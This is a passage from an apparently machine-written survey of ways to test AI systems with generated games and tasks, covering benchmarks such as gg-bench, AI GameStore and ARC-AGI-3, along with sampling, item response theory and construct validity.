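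GVGAI-LLM also tests little learning, because the standard prompt explains the rules and includes no earlier moves. A history of play did not consistently help the six models that were given one. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model can read rules and a map and plan from them, whereas Schaul and colleagues wanted agents to improve by playing.

### Letting a language model write the games

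An evaluator who uses a language model to generate games no longer needs a special description language. Verma, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, 2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to write rulebooks for 1,000 two-player, turn-based games and then a program for each. This cost $1,162. They called the resulting test gg-bench.

Many of the programs were unusable, so the researchers removed games that crashed, never ended or had too many possible moves. For each remaining game, they trained a small neural network by having it play against itself for a million steps, and saved four versions of the network along the way. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, which left only 126 games. The losing version became the opponent for the language models, so every opponent was known to be beatable.

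The last filter is meant to ensure that better players get better scores, but it may not do so reliably. From the paper's description, each pair of versions appears to have played only six matches. In a game of pure luck, there is about a 77% chance that one version would win five or more matches in at least one of the six pairs. More matches per pair would make it much harder for such games to pass.

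Each language model played 30 matches of every game, with the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves in its prompt. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. Models trained to reason at length won more often. o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The results show that a model can write games it can't reliably win, which is what the method needs. This isn't surprising, since people also find it easier to write the rules of a strategy game than to play it well.

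The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20.3% to 36.7% of the total, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games were the easiest to program correctly. The resulting mix therefore reflects what o1 could program and a small network could learn, which may have little to do with what a general system needs.

It is also hard to tell how new the games are. A plagiarism detector found only moderate similarity between their programs, but different programs can implement familiar ideas. In one game, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and the player who can't move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and mirroring the opponent's moves. This trick solves many older games, so a model that has already learned it doesn't have to work out anything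 new.

The quality of the games depends heavily on the model that writes them. When GPT-4o wrote the 1,000 games, only 10 survived, and eight of those were nearly identical variants of tic-tac-toe. Verma and colleagues expect better models to write harder games, which would keep the test from saturating. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 supports this, but a harder game from a better model may still resemble games in other models' training data.

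Another way to get varied games is to learn from the ones people invent. NYU's *AI generates playful, human-like games* describes a study in which people made up nearly 100 games with the objects in virtual rooms. A model then created its own games on the same principles, and human raters couldn't distinguish them from the ones people had made. This suggests that a program can imitate how people design simple games, but it doesn't show that the games would make a good test.

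### Rebuilding games that people enjoy

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) starts from games that are already popular. It defines the "Multiverse of Human Games" as all the games that people could design and enjoy, together with how likely people are to create and spread each one. The definition therefore includes both a space of tasks and an environment distribution. A universal distribution, by contrast, gives most of its weight to games that nobody would build or want to play.

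They argue that play prepares people for real challenges, so people design and pass on games that exercise the abilities they need. For example, strategy games involve planning, and role-playing games involve understanding other people. If human games collectively require the whole range of human abilities, an agent that can learn any of them as quickly and as well as a person should have that range too.

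Commercial games are hard to use directly because of copyright, incompatible software and the speed of play, and models may have trained on them. AI GameStore therefore rebuilds them in four stages:

1. The researchers collected the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, for a total of 7,500 chart positions, and added 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which could become short browser games with a score, and 100 remained.
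2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version of each game from its description. After automated tests for bugs, one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix. This took about 30 minutes per game.
3. Three of the researchers rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, such as memory, planning and physical reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 5.
4. People and models played the games with the same amount of game time.

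The 106 human participants each played 10 randomly assigned games for 120 seconds per game, so about ten people played each game. The seven models were Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. The models couldn't respond in real time, so the harness paused the game every second. At each pause, the model saw recent screenshots and chose which keys to press in each of the next five 0.2-second steps. It could also keep notes.

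The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, though a table in the same paper lists the top score as 8.26%, for GPT-5.2. The top six models didn't differ significantly.

Models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human median on most of the others, so the overall figure of about 8% isn't a typical score for a single game. Ying and colleagues combined the games with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so scores close to zero lower the total sharply. They counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%, because a single zero would otherwise reduce the whole result to zero. A model that reached 25% on 65 games and nothing on the other 35 would get about 8% by this method, compared with about 16% by an ordinary average. If the minimum were 0.1%, the same model would get under 4%.

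Slow reactions probably don't explain the gap. Models took at least 12 times as long as people, but the game paused while they responded, and they scored about the same on games that require little timing or coordination as on the others.

Ying and colleagues found that models struggled most with memory, planning and learning how an unfamiliar game works. In a version of a puzzle about pouring coloured water between tubes, for example, GPT-5.2 kept trying a pour that the game didn't allow. The evidence for this ranking is thin, however, because only four games mainly tested planning, only three mainly tested learning unfamiliar rules, and none mainly tested memory. Also, when a model fails a game with several demands, any one of them may be the cause.

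To check whether the rebuilt games resembled the originals, the researchers asked 25 people to play adapted games and then watch clips of the source game and of an unrelated one. The participants rated similarity from 0 to 100:

| | Source game | Unrelated game |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 79.7 | 11.5 |
| How the game works | 85.6 | 16.8 |
| Mental abilities required | 80.6 | 29.9 |

The high ratings for the source games suggest that the adaptations keep the main idea, but the comparison with an unrelated game is easy to pass. Even a poor copy of a bubble-shooting game looks more like its source than like a racing game. The study also covered only ten games, and two minutes of play can't show whether later levels of the original require something different.

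Those ten games are public, and the researchers keep the other 90 private to limit training on them. They consider the public games representative because people found them about as difficult and fun as the full set, and models scored similarly on both. But the average planning demand is 2.20 in the public games and 0.95 in the full set, so a system that plans unusually well could look better on the public games than on all 100.

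The only later model in the paper is Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 12.46% on the ten public games using the coding tool Claude Code, compared with 5.91% for Claude Opus 4.5 using the standard harness. Both the model and the harness changed, and with only ten games the uncertainty is large. The 8.5% figure is for models from 2025, and no published figure covers GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which made a very large difference on another set of unfamiliar games.

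### Designing every game by hand

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of 135 games that an in-house studio made without a generator. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided making games that resemble existing ones, whereas AI GameStore rebuilds popular games. Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, argued in 2019 for handmade tasks over tasks generated by a fixed program.

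The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key. They rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the agent learned in earlier ones.

The studio also had a practical check for novelty. If two games each take a 200-line program to solve, but one program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. Two grids from the key-and-door class would fail this check, because the same short program solves them. The designers avoided games that take one mechanism and scale up its size or difficulty, which is how many generated classes work. This keeps the games varied, but an evaluator then can't raise one parameter to find where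 an agent begins to fail.

Ten people tried each game, and the studio accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. For a completed level, it is

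$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is a typical successful person's number of actions and a is the agent's. An agent that needs 20 actions when a person needs 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the agent's score on a whole game can't exceed 100%. Thinking is free, since only actions in the game count.

In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model must write down anything it needs to remember. It scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves hidden reasoning between moves. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported.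 That score also came from the adapted harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports a finding by Julian Togelius, a co-author of the 2011 proposal, that people learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model. That is no longer true of the games in ARC-AGI-3, at least when speed is measured by the number of actions.

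A rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could come from better exploration and reasoning, from training on similar games, or from both. ARC Prize believes that training on similar tasks had weakened its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize tries to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them different from the public ones. It has reported no comparable sign that GPT-6 Astra was already familiar with the test. It considers the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but not proof of general intelligence.

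Systems built for the test can also do well. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team led an earlier round with a small open model that writes Python code to play each game. The competition uses a separate set of private games, so the winning score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's. It does show that developers can prepare for the format without seeing the games.

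### Worlds built by coding agents

Board games, arcade games and coloured grids leave out much of what a robot would face. A coding agent can build more realistic worlds by writing code for a commercial game engine, as SimCoder does with Unreal Engine 5 in *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026). Given a prompt such as "build a residential neighborhood with parallel streets and a park", SimCoder places objects, checks the result and makes corrections.

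One program checks for physical faults, such as overlapping or floating objects, and a vision-language model compares screenshots with the prompt. In one example, a maze had five collisions and no clear path, so SimCoder removed some of the obstacles and saved the method for later worlds. Before a world becomes a task, a standard map of walkable areas confirms that the agent can reach the goal.

On nine test scenes, the coding agent's quality score rose from 0.16 out of 1 without special tools to 0.45 with them, and the cycle of checking and correcting added another 0.10. When the agent worked from text with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, at least 98% of objects were free of collisions, but it scored only 0.63 for following the prompt, so a world can be physically sound and still differ from what the evaluator requested.

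SimWorld Studio is mainly a tool for training. SimCoder makes new worlds harder or easier depending on how well the agent is doing, which raised the agent's success rate by 18 percentage points over training in fixed worlds. The trained agent scored 40 points higher than an untrained one. To use SimWorld Studio as a test, an evaluator would have to switch off the difficulty adjustment and give every agent the same saved worlds.

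In all the tasks in these experiments, the agent has to navigate, either to reach a place or to find an object. The streets and buildings vary much more than the tasks do. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering* that researchers have good ways to check whether generated environments are correct, but have studied their diversity, complexity and realism much less.

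### Are human games a fair sample?

Human games have two advantages over the other sources. People can play them, so a system's score can be compared with human scores, and their popularity shows that they aren't trivial or impossible. They also cover more kinds of activity than any of the description languages. When Ying and colleagues compared their 100 games with about 345,000 titles from game catalogues, the nearest matches came from 29 of the 31 largest genres.

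But people choose games because they are fun, and much important work isn't fun. Checking invoices or keeping a server running takes patience and has no score, and mistakes may go unnoticed for weeks. The claim that games prepare people for life is also more plausible for chess or team sports than for phone games that are popular because they pass the time.

AI GameStore narrows the sample further by including only games that are playable within minutes, use only a keyboard and need little prior knowledge. Stories, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes are under-represented, and only one game depends mainly on social reasoning. Ying and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to add longer and more social games.

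Longer games can give different results. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played it up to 30 times each, with the rulebook and encouragement to take notes, but Epoch AI saw almost no improvement, a weakness that a two-minute episode can't reveal. From GPT-6 Astra onwards, the best models have scored above the median person on average. Their higher scores alone don't show whether they now learn from repeated play or were better from the start.

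Human games also favour people. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* points out that life experience helps when learning a new game. Designers count on that experience. Most adults already know, for example, that a bird launched from a slingshot will follow a curve. Designers also rarely keep a game that people can't learn. Comparing models with people on such games is a good way to find human abilities that the models lack, but it doesn't measure abilities that people don't have.

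Ying and colleagues accept that the games in AI GameStore suit people, since they aim to measure "human-like general intelligence". One of them, Hernández-Orallo, had worked on a 2011 pilot that used abstract environments meant to favour no species or machine. That pilot failed to distinguish people from a Q-learning agent. AI GameStore clearly distinguishes people from models, partly because its games suit people.

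Whether that makes the sample fair depends on what the system is for. An assistant that has to take over varied human tasks needs many of the abilities that human games exercise, but not in the same proportions as an app store's most popular games. A system that controls a power grid has to track thousands of changing values at once, which no popular game requires. An evaluator could use the ratings of what each game demands to give more weight to planning or memory. But only four of the games depend mainly on planning and none depend mainly on memory, so the test would first need many more of both kinds.

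## How should results on generated tasks be sampled, combined and read?

Giving planning games more weight would change every system's average score, just as changing the mix of easy and hard grids does. Burnell, Burden and colleagues give an extreme example in *Not a Number*. An agent that has to find its way to a reward succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The evaluator then adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes them all, its score rises from 50% to 95.5%, though it is no better at finding its way.

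Using more kinds of task doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can still raise its average by specializing in a subset of them, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that always solves four of ten kinds of task and never solves the other six averages 40%, the same as an agent that solves every kind 40% of the time.

Burnell and colleagues propose sorting trials into cells by features such as the reward's size and distance, and averaging the success rates of the cells. Adding trials to a cell makes its success rate more precise without giving it more weight. But the average still depends on how the evaluator chooses the cells. If the 100 original trials form one cell and the 1,000 easy ones form another, the average is 75%. If the evaluator splits the easy trials into three cells by distance, the average rises to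 87.5%. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate for each cell along with the average.

### Which kinds of chance does the error bar cover?

A score on generated tasks can vary with the task class, the parameter setting, the seed and how the system acts on a particular run. Repeating runs of the same instance reduces only the last kind of variation.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the grids at some setting and 10% of the time on the other half, so its true average is 50%. With m grids and r runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

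$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_{grid}}{m} + \frac{V_{run}}{m\,r}$$

Here V_grid, the variance between grids, is 0.16, and V_run, the variance between runs of the same grid, is 0.09. The table shows three ways to spend 500 runs, with approximate 95% margins in percentage points:

| Grids | Runs of each | Margin if the evaluator treats all runs as independent | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ±4 | ±35 |
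| 100 | 5 | ±4 | ±8 |
| 500 | 1 | ±4 | ±4 |

With five grids, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same kind. The evaluator would then measure about 90% or about 10%, and the 500 runs would agree so closely that the result would look very precise.

The best way to estimate an average is therefore to use a new instance for every run. Checking whether instances with the same settings are equally hard still requires repeated runs, but two per instance are enough. In the example, the two results would differ on 18% of grids, compared with 50% if the agent had an even chance of success on every grid.

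The same reasoning applies to settings and classes. Testing an agent on five hundred 7-by-7 grids does not measure how it would do on 15-by-15 grids. Agentick has 3,700 evaluation episodes but only 37 tasks, so a claim about how an agent would do on other such tasks rests on a sample of 37. If the agent's scores on the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin would be about ±0.10 however many seeds the evaluator used. That margin also assumes that the 37 tasks are a random sample of a larger population, which they are not.

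### Getting more precision from the same runs

Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient averages an agent's rewards over randomly generated programs. To get precise scores, they used 10,000 samples per test for most agents and three techniques to reduce variance.

Stratified sampling divides the tasks into groups, called strata, and weights each group's average result by the group's known probability. The evaluator can then run more tasks from the groups where results vary most. The best number of runs for a group is proportional to its probability times the standard deviation of its results.

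Suppose 90% of the grids in a class are easy and 10% are hard, and an agent solves the easy ones 99% of the time and the hard ones 50% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the evaluator gets the most precise estimate by using about 640 easy grids and 360 hard ones. This estimate is as precise as one from about 2,850 grids drawn at random. The evaluator has to weight the group averages by 90% and 10%, which gives 94%. A plain average over the 1,000 runs would give about 81%.

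Legg and Veness used stratified sampling, grouping programs by length and by whether they contained certain patterns of symbols. They didn't know the standard deviation within each group in advance, so their sampler estimated it during the test and adjusted how many programs it drew from each group. For the HLQ(λ) agent, it cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and drew more programs of 20 to 40 symbols. Stratified sampling made the test about four times as efficient.

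For comparing two agents, Legg and Veness used common random numbers, which means giving both agents the same sample of tasks. The variance of the difference between their scores A and B is

$$\text{Var}(B - A) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

If both agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls. Suppose agent A solves 120 of 200 grids and agent B solves 130. If each had its own random grids, the difference would be 5 points with a margin of about ±9.5, so it could easily be chance. If both had the same grids and B solved every grid that A solved plus ten more, the margin would be about ±3. Sharing grids doesn't make either agent's own score more precise, because the shared sample may be an easy one.

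The third technique, antithetic variates, pairs tasks so that a lucky result on one tends to come with an unlucky result on the other. Legg and Veness ran each program with both settings of its sign bit, which reverses the rewards. This worked extremely well for the random agent, but for the other agents the improvement was usually less than a factor of 1.5, probably because a learning agent can do well in both versions.

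Few classes have such natural opposites. In the key-and-door class, an evaluator could pair each grid with its mirror image, but most agents would find both about equally hard. Their results would be positively correlated, so using a second, unrelated grid instead of the mirror image would reduce the variance more. Mirror images are more useful for checking whether an agent favours one side.

### Success at each level of difficulty

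An evaluator can plot success against a feature that makes the task harder, instead of reporting one average. In the navigation example, the 1,000 easy trials would make the curve more precise at the easy end and leave the rest unchanged. If success falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% along the curve, the evaluator can summarize the curve by the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time. This summary doesn't depend on how many tasks were at each level, though it depends on the difficulty scale.

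Burnell and colleagues applied this idea to the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which programs attempted tasks from animal research in a simulated 3D arena. They examined 68 agents on 99 simple tasks that involved reaching a reward. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and worse as they became smaller and more distant. Sparklemotion's results didn't follow this pattern, but it did much better when rewards were on one side of the arena than on the other. A user could rely on Juohmaru when rewards were large and close, but couldn't learn this from its success rate alone.

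Burnell and colleagues also predicted held-out results. Always predicting success was wrong 45.3% of the time, and predictions from each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. The error fell to 20.6% with a model that used the agent's identity, the reward's size and distance, and whether the reward was in front of the agent or behind it. But they split the competition's results without explicitly separating its tasks, so the model may have been trained on other agents' results on the same tasks. Its error could be higher on new tasks.

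### Item response theory and adaptive tests

When no feature measures difficulty well, evaluators can estimate it from the results. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where a sets how sharply success falls as items get harder. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If a is 1 and ability is one unit higher than difficulty, P is 73%. A program finds the values that best fit the whole table of results. Two systems can be compared even if they took different instances, as long as enough instances or other systems connect their results.

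Estimates of an item's difficulty or a system's ability can change when researchers add other items or systems, as Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) note in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. This matters more for AI than for people because the set of current AI systems changes every few months.

A new instance also has no difficulty value until some systems have attempted it. An older variant, the linear logistic test model, avoids this by calculating difficulty from an item's features. For the key-and-door class, the formula could be

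$$b = w_0 + w_1 n + w_2 k + w_3 d$$

The weights w come from earlier results, and the generator supplies n, k and d for any new grid. If size and doors interact, the formula also needs a term for n × k.

Once an evaluator can predict difficulty, the test can adapt to the system, as the anytime test does by raising the level after good results. Under item response theory, the information an instance provides about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the system's probability of solving it. This is highest when P is 50%, and an instance the system would solve 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much. A generator suits adaptive testing because it can keep producing instances near the right level, while a fixed list may have only a few.

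In an adaptive test, strong and weak systems can both end up solving about half their instances, so only their estimated abilities can be compared. Adaptive testing fails if the difficulty scale doesn't fit the system. In the MultiNet mazes, for example, the length of the shortest solution helped predict Claude Opus 4.8's progress but hardly helped predict GPT-6 Astra's.

Another way to choose instances, suggested by Burnell and colleagues, is to test where a model's predictions are least certain. For one agent in the competition, the model predicted almost certain success in some untested cells and borderline results in others, so further tests would be more useful in the borderline cells. An evaluator should still try a few instances from the cells that look safe, since those predictions could be wrong.

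### Inferring abilities from what tasks demand

Burden and colleagues developed measurement layouts, which estimate several abilities of one system without using results from other systems. The evaluator records what each task demands, such as seeing a small object or travelling a long way, and writes a formula that relates abilities and demands to success.

For 69 of the Animal-AI tasks, the main part of the formula was roughly

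$$P = \sigma(\text{navigation} - \text{distance} + \text{side bias}) \times \sigma(\text{vision} - \text{smallness})$$

The function σ turns a positive margin into a probability above 50% and a negative margin into one below 50%. The formula also includes a penalty for rewards behind the agent and an allowance for noise. Burden and colleagues multiplied the two parts because good vision can't make up for an inability to move. An agent with a 90% chance of seeing the reward and a 50% chance of reaching it succeeds 45% of the time.

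A program then infers an agent's abilities from its results. If the agent reaches small rewards nearby but not large ones far away, its navigation is probably the weak point. But 69 tasks allow only rough estimates. For example, the estimate of Juohmaru's navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08.

Burden and colleagues tested the method's predictions on a held-out 20% of the tasks and repeated this 15 times. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted results on the held-out tasks better than the agent's average did. The average already predicted results well for agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

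They also tested whether the method recovers true abilities. One team simulated 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses on a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Another team, which didn't know how the agents worked, described about 75% of them correctly from their results. It failed to identify the "fraudsters", agents that used tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups, because the layout had no variable for the type of task. An evaluator using the method can therefore find a weakness they have thought of, but may mistake an unforeseen trick for an ability.

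### Scales for comparing different kinds of task

A measurement layout needs an expert to write a formula for each class. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead rate every task on the same 18 scales. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, others cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written descriptions of each level. The rated collection is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

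The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. In a later journal version with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that about a tenth as many people should be able to solve a question at each step up. They used this as a rule of thumb and left a proper calibration for later. They also considered setting some levels with generated tasks, such as reasoning problems with more and more steps, but concluded that each generator would produce its own scale that couldn't be compared with the others.

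A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and solved 62% of the relevant questions. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its success rate to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

Ability depends less on the choice of questions than an average does, but it still depends on it somewhat. When a question is at level 4 on one demand, the other demands could all be 0 or all be 4, and a set of questions with more 4s would probably produce a lower ability. The strongest models have abilities above 5, where the collection has almost no questions. Those values are extrapolations and depend partly on an assumption, built into the fitted curve, that success falls to zero at level 20.

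Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to estimate that model's chance of success from the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers measured how well each program separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated and actual success rates.

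| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

For comparison, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question text, also reached an AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks and fell only to 0.79 on new ones, but its calibration error on new tasks was 0.075. The main advantage of the scales on new tasks was therefore more accurate probabilities, as they improved AUROC only slightly. On new benchmarks, the fine-tuned model did much worse.

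The predictions became less reliable on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. This is a concern because most current systems reason at length. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the collection has few questions hard enough to challenge the best of them.

### Do these methods work for agents?

ADeLe contains few interactive tasks, and its scales don't cover navigation, so its results provide little information about generated games. Researchers have applied related methods to agents, with mixed success.

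*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied measurement layouts to language-model agents in simulated social situations. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For some agents, every method predicted scores less accurately than the baseline. The layouts' advantage was that they produced ability profiles, which the paper shows only for agents whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well.

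*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies measurement layouts to 16 abilities to judge which work an AI system could do. According to the paper, one system's results aren't enough to tell whether the system is strong in an ability or the tasks depend more on it. Using data from many systems could help separate the two, but would make the method less independent of other systems.

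An agent's actions can provide information that its final result doesn't. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), a language model first lists what a task requires. In a separate step, it checks a record of the agent's actions against that list without being told which model took those actions. It can mark a requirement as failed or as "not exposed", so the evaluator can distinguish a step that went wrong from one that never came up.

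Good predictions of agents' results may reflect only how hard the tasks are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only information available before the agent started, yet reached an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent during the run. Such a predictor can help a user decide which problems to give the agent, but not when to interrupt a run, because it gives every run of the same problem the same chance of success. To test a predictor meant for interrupting runs, an evaluator needs problems on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

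### What to report

For others to repeat the test and calculate a different average, an evaluator should publish:

- the generator's version, the parameter ranges and the probability of drawing each setting
- the seeds, or at least the parameter values of each instance if the seeds have to stay secret
- the exact model, prompt and harness, with any limits on steps, time or cost
- the result of every run, with a label showing which runs used the same instance
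- the rule for choosing instances, if the sampling was stratified or adaptive
- the number of faulty instances and crashed runs, and how the score treats them
- the kinds of variation that the error bars include

With these details, readers can adapt the result to their own needs. Suppose an evaluator draws 900 easy grids and 100 hard ones, and an agent solves 99% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 94%. A user who expects half of all tasks to be hard can recalculate the average as 74.5%. The margin of error grows from about ±1.5 points to about ±5 because half the weight in the new average comes from only 100 grids. If the evaluator had drawn no hard grids, reweighting would not help, and the user would have to run the generator again.

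## Does success in a generated class show a general ability?

Testing an agent on more grids from the same generator can show how well it does on those grids, but not whether it is good at planning or only at grids. Psychologists call an ability such as planning a construct. They can't measure it directly, as they can height, so they infer it from performance on tasks. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its designers say it measures.

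### What would count as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of validity that matter for language-model benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator claims that the key-and-door class measures planning. The evaluator would then need evidence of these kinds:

| Kind of validity | What the evaluator would have to show |
|---|---|
| Content | The grids cover the important parts of planning, including what to do when a plan fails |
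| Convergent | Agents that do well on the grids also do well on other planning tests |
| Discriminant | Grid scores agree less closely with tests of other abilities, such as vocabulary |
| Criterion | Grid scores go with success at something useful, such as scheduling deliveries |

The key-and-door class leaves out parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Nothing goes wrong in the grid once the agent has a sound plan, and the goal never changes partway through. The evaluator can widen the class or make a narrower claim, for example that the class measures whether an agent can order steps when each one unlocks the next.

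The other three kinds of evidence are correlations, and a correlation alone doesn't show what causes it. An agent might do well on the grids and on three other planning tests because all four draw their maps in text and the agent reads such maps well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore distinguishes correlations with other measures from construct representation, the question of which mental processes a test item involves. Generators are well suited to studying construct representation because the evaluator can predict which features should make a task harder, change them, and check whether the difficulty changes as predicted.

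### Radicals and incidentals

Psychologists who use programs to generate test items distinguish radicals, which are features that should change an item's difficulty, from incidentals, which are surface features that should not. In the key-and-door class, n, k and d are meant to be radicals, and the details set by the seed are meant to be incidentals.

A listening test shows how radicals can support a claim about an ability. In *Development and Validation of the Computerised Adaptive Beat Alignment Test (CA-BAT)*, the listener has to distinguish a beep track that falls on the beat of the music from a lure that is slightly off. If the test measures perception of the beat, lures closer to the beat should be harder to reject. Answers that fit this prediction support both the theory of how people do the task and the validity of the test.

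Radicals sometimes predict difficulty very well. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews generators for reasoning, spatial and numerical tests. With one common design method, predicted and measured difficulty usually correlated at 0.70 to 0.90. With a stricter method, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.96. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in difficulty that the radicals explain, which is about 49–81% for the first method and 79–92% for the second.

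A designer who can accurately predict which items will be hard knows what makes them hard, but the cause may have nothing to do with the ability being tested. If a generator printed its grids in smaller and smaller type, type size would predict difficulty very well, but the test would be measuring eyesight instead of the intended ability.

The other half of the check is whether the incidentals make no difference. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) describes two ways to test this and applies both to a generated memory test. People get one minute to memorize 20 emblems, each inside a frame, and then pick the right frame for each emblem. The radical, which has three levels, is how similar the figures look. The incidentals are the pairing of emblems and frames, their positions, and the wrong answers offered.

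In one study, 208 people all took the same nine items. In the other, 204 people each took nine new items that nobody else saw. Recall varied with the level of the radical in both studies. People remembered an average of about 11, 9 and 7 pairs at the three levels in the first study, and the means in the second were nearly the same.

When everyone takes the same items, researchers can estimate how much the items at one level differ in difficulty. At each level, these differences made up only 2–6% of the combined variance from people and items. But each level had only three items, so the estimates are very uncertain, and one is compatible with a share above 50%. The second study used far more items, and the unexplained variation stayed about the same. If incidentals mattered a lot, it would have grown, because some people would have drawn easier items than others.

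Surface changes with small average effects can still matter in a single comparison. An earlier analysis of the first study found that two items at the middle level differed by 1.11 pairs. People scored about 1.7 pairs lower at the middle level than at the easy level, so a surface change that was supposed to make no difference had almost two-thirds the effect of a change of level.

Evaluators of AI systems can use the same two designs, with seeds in place of items. They can also reset an agent before repeating a seed, so that it doesn't remember the first attempt as a person would.

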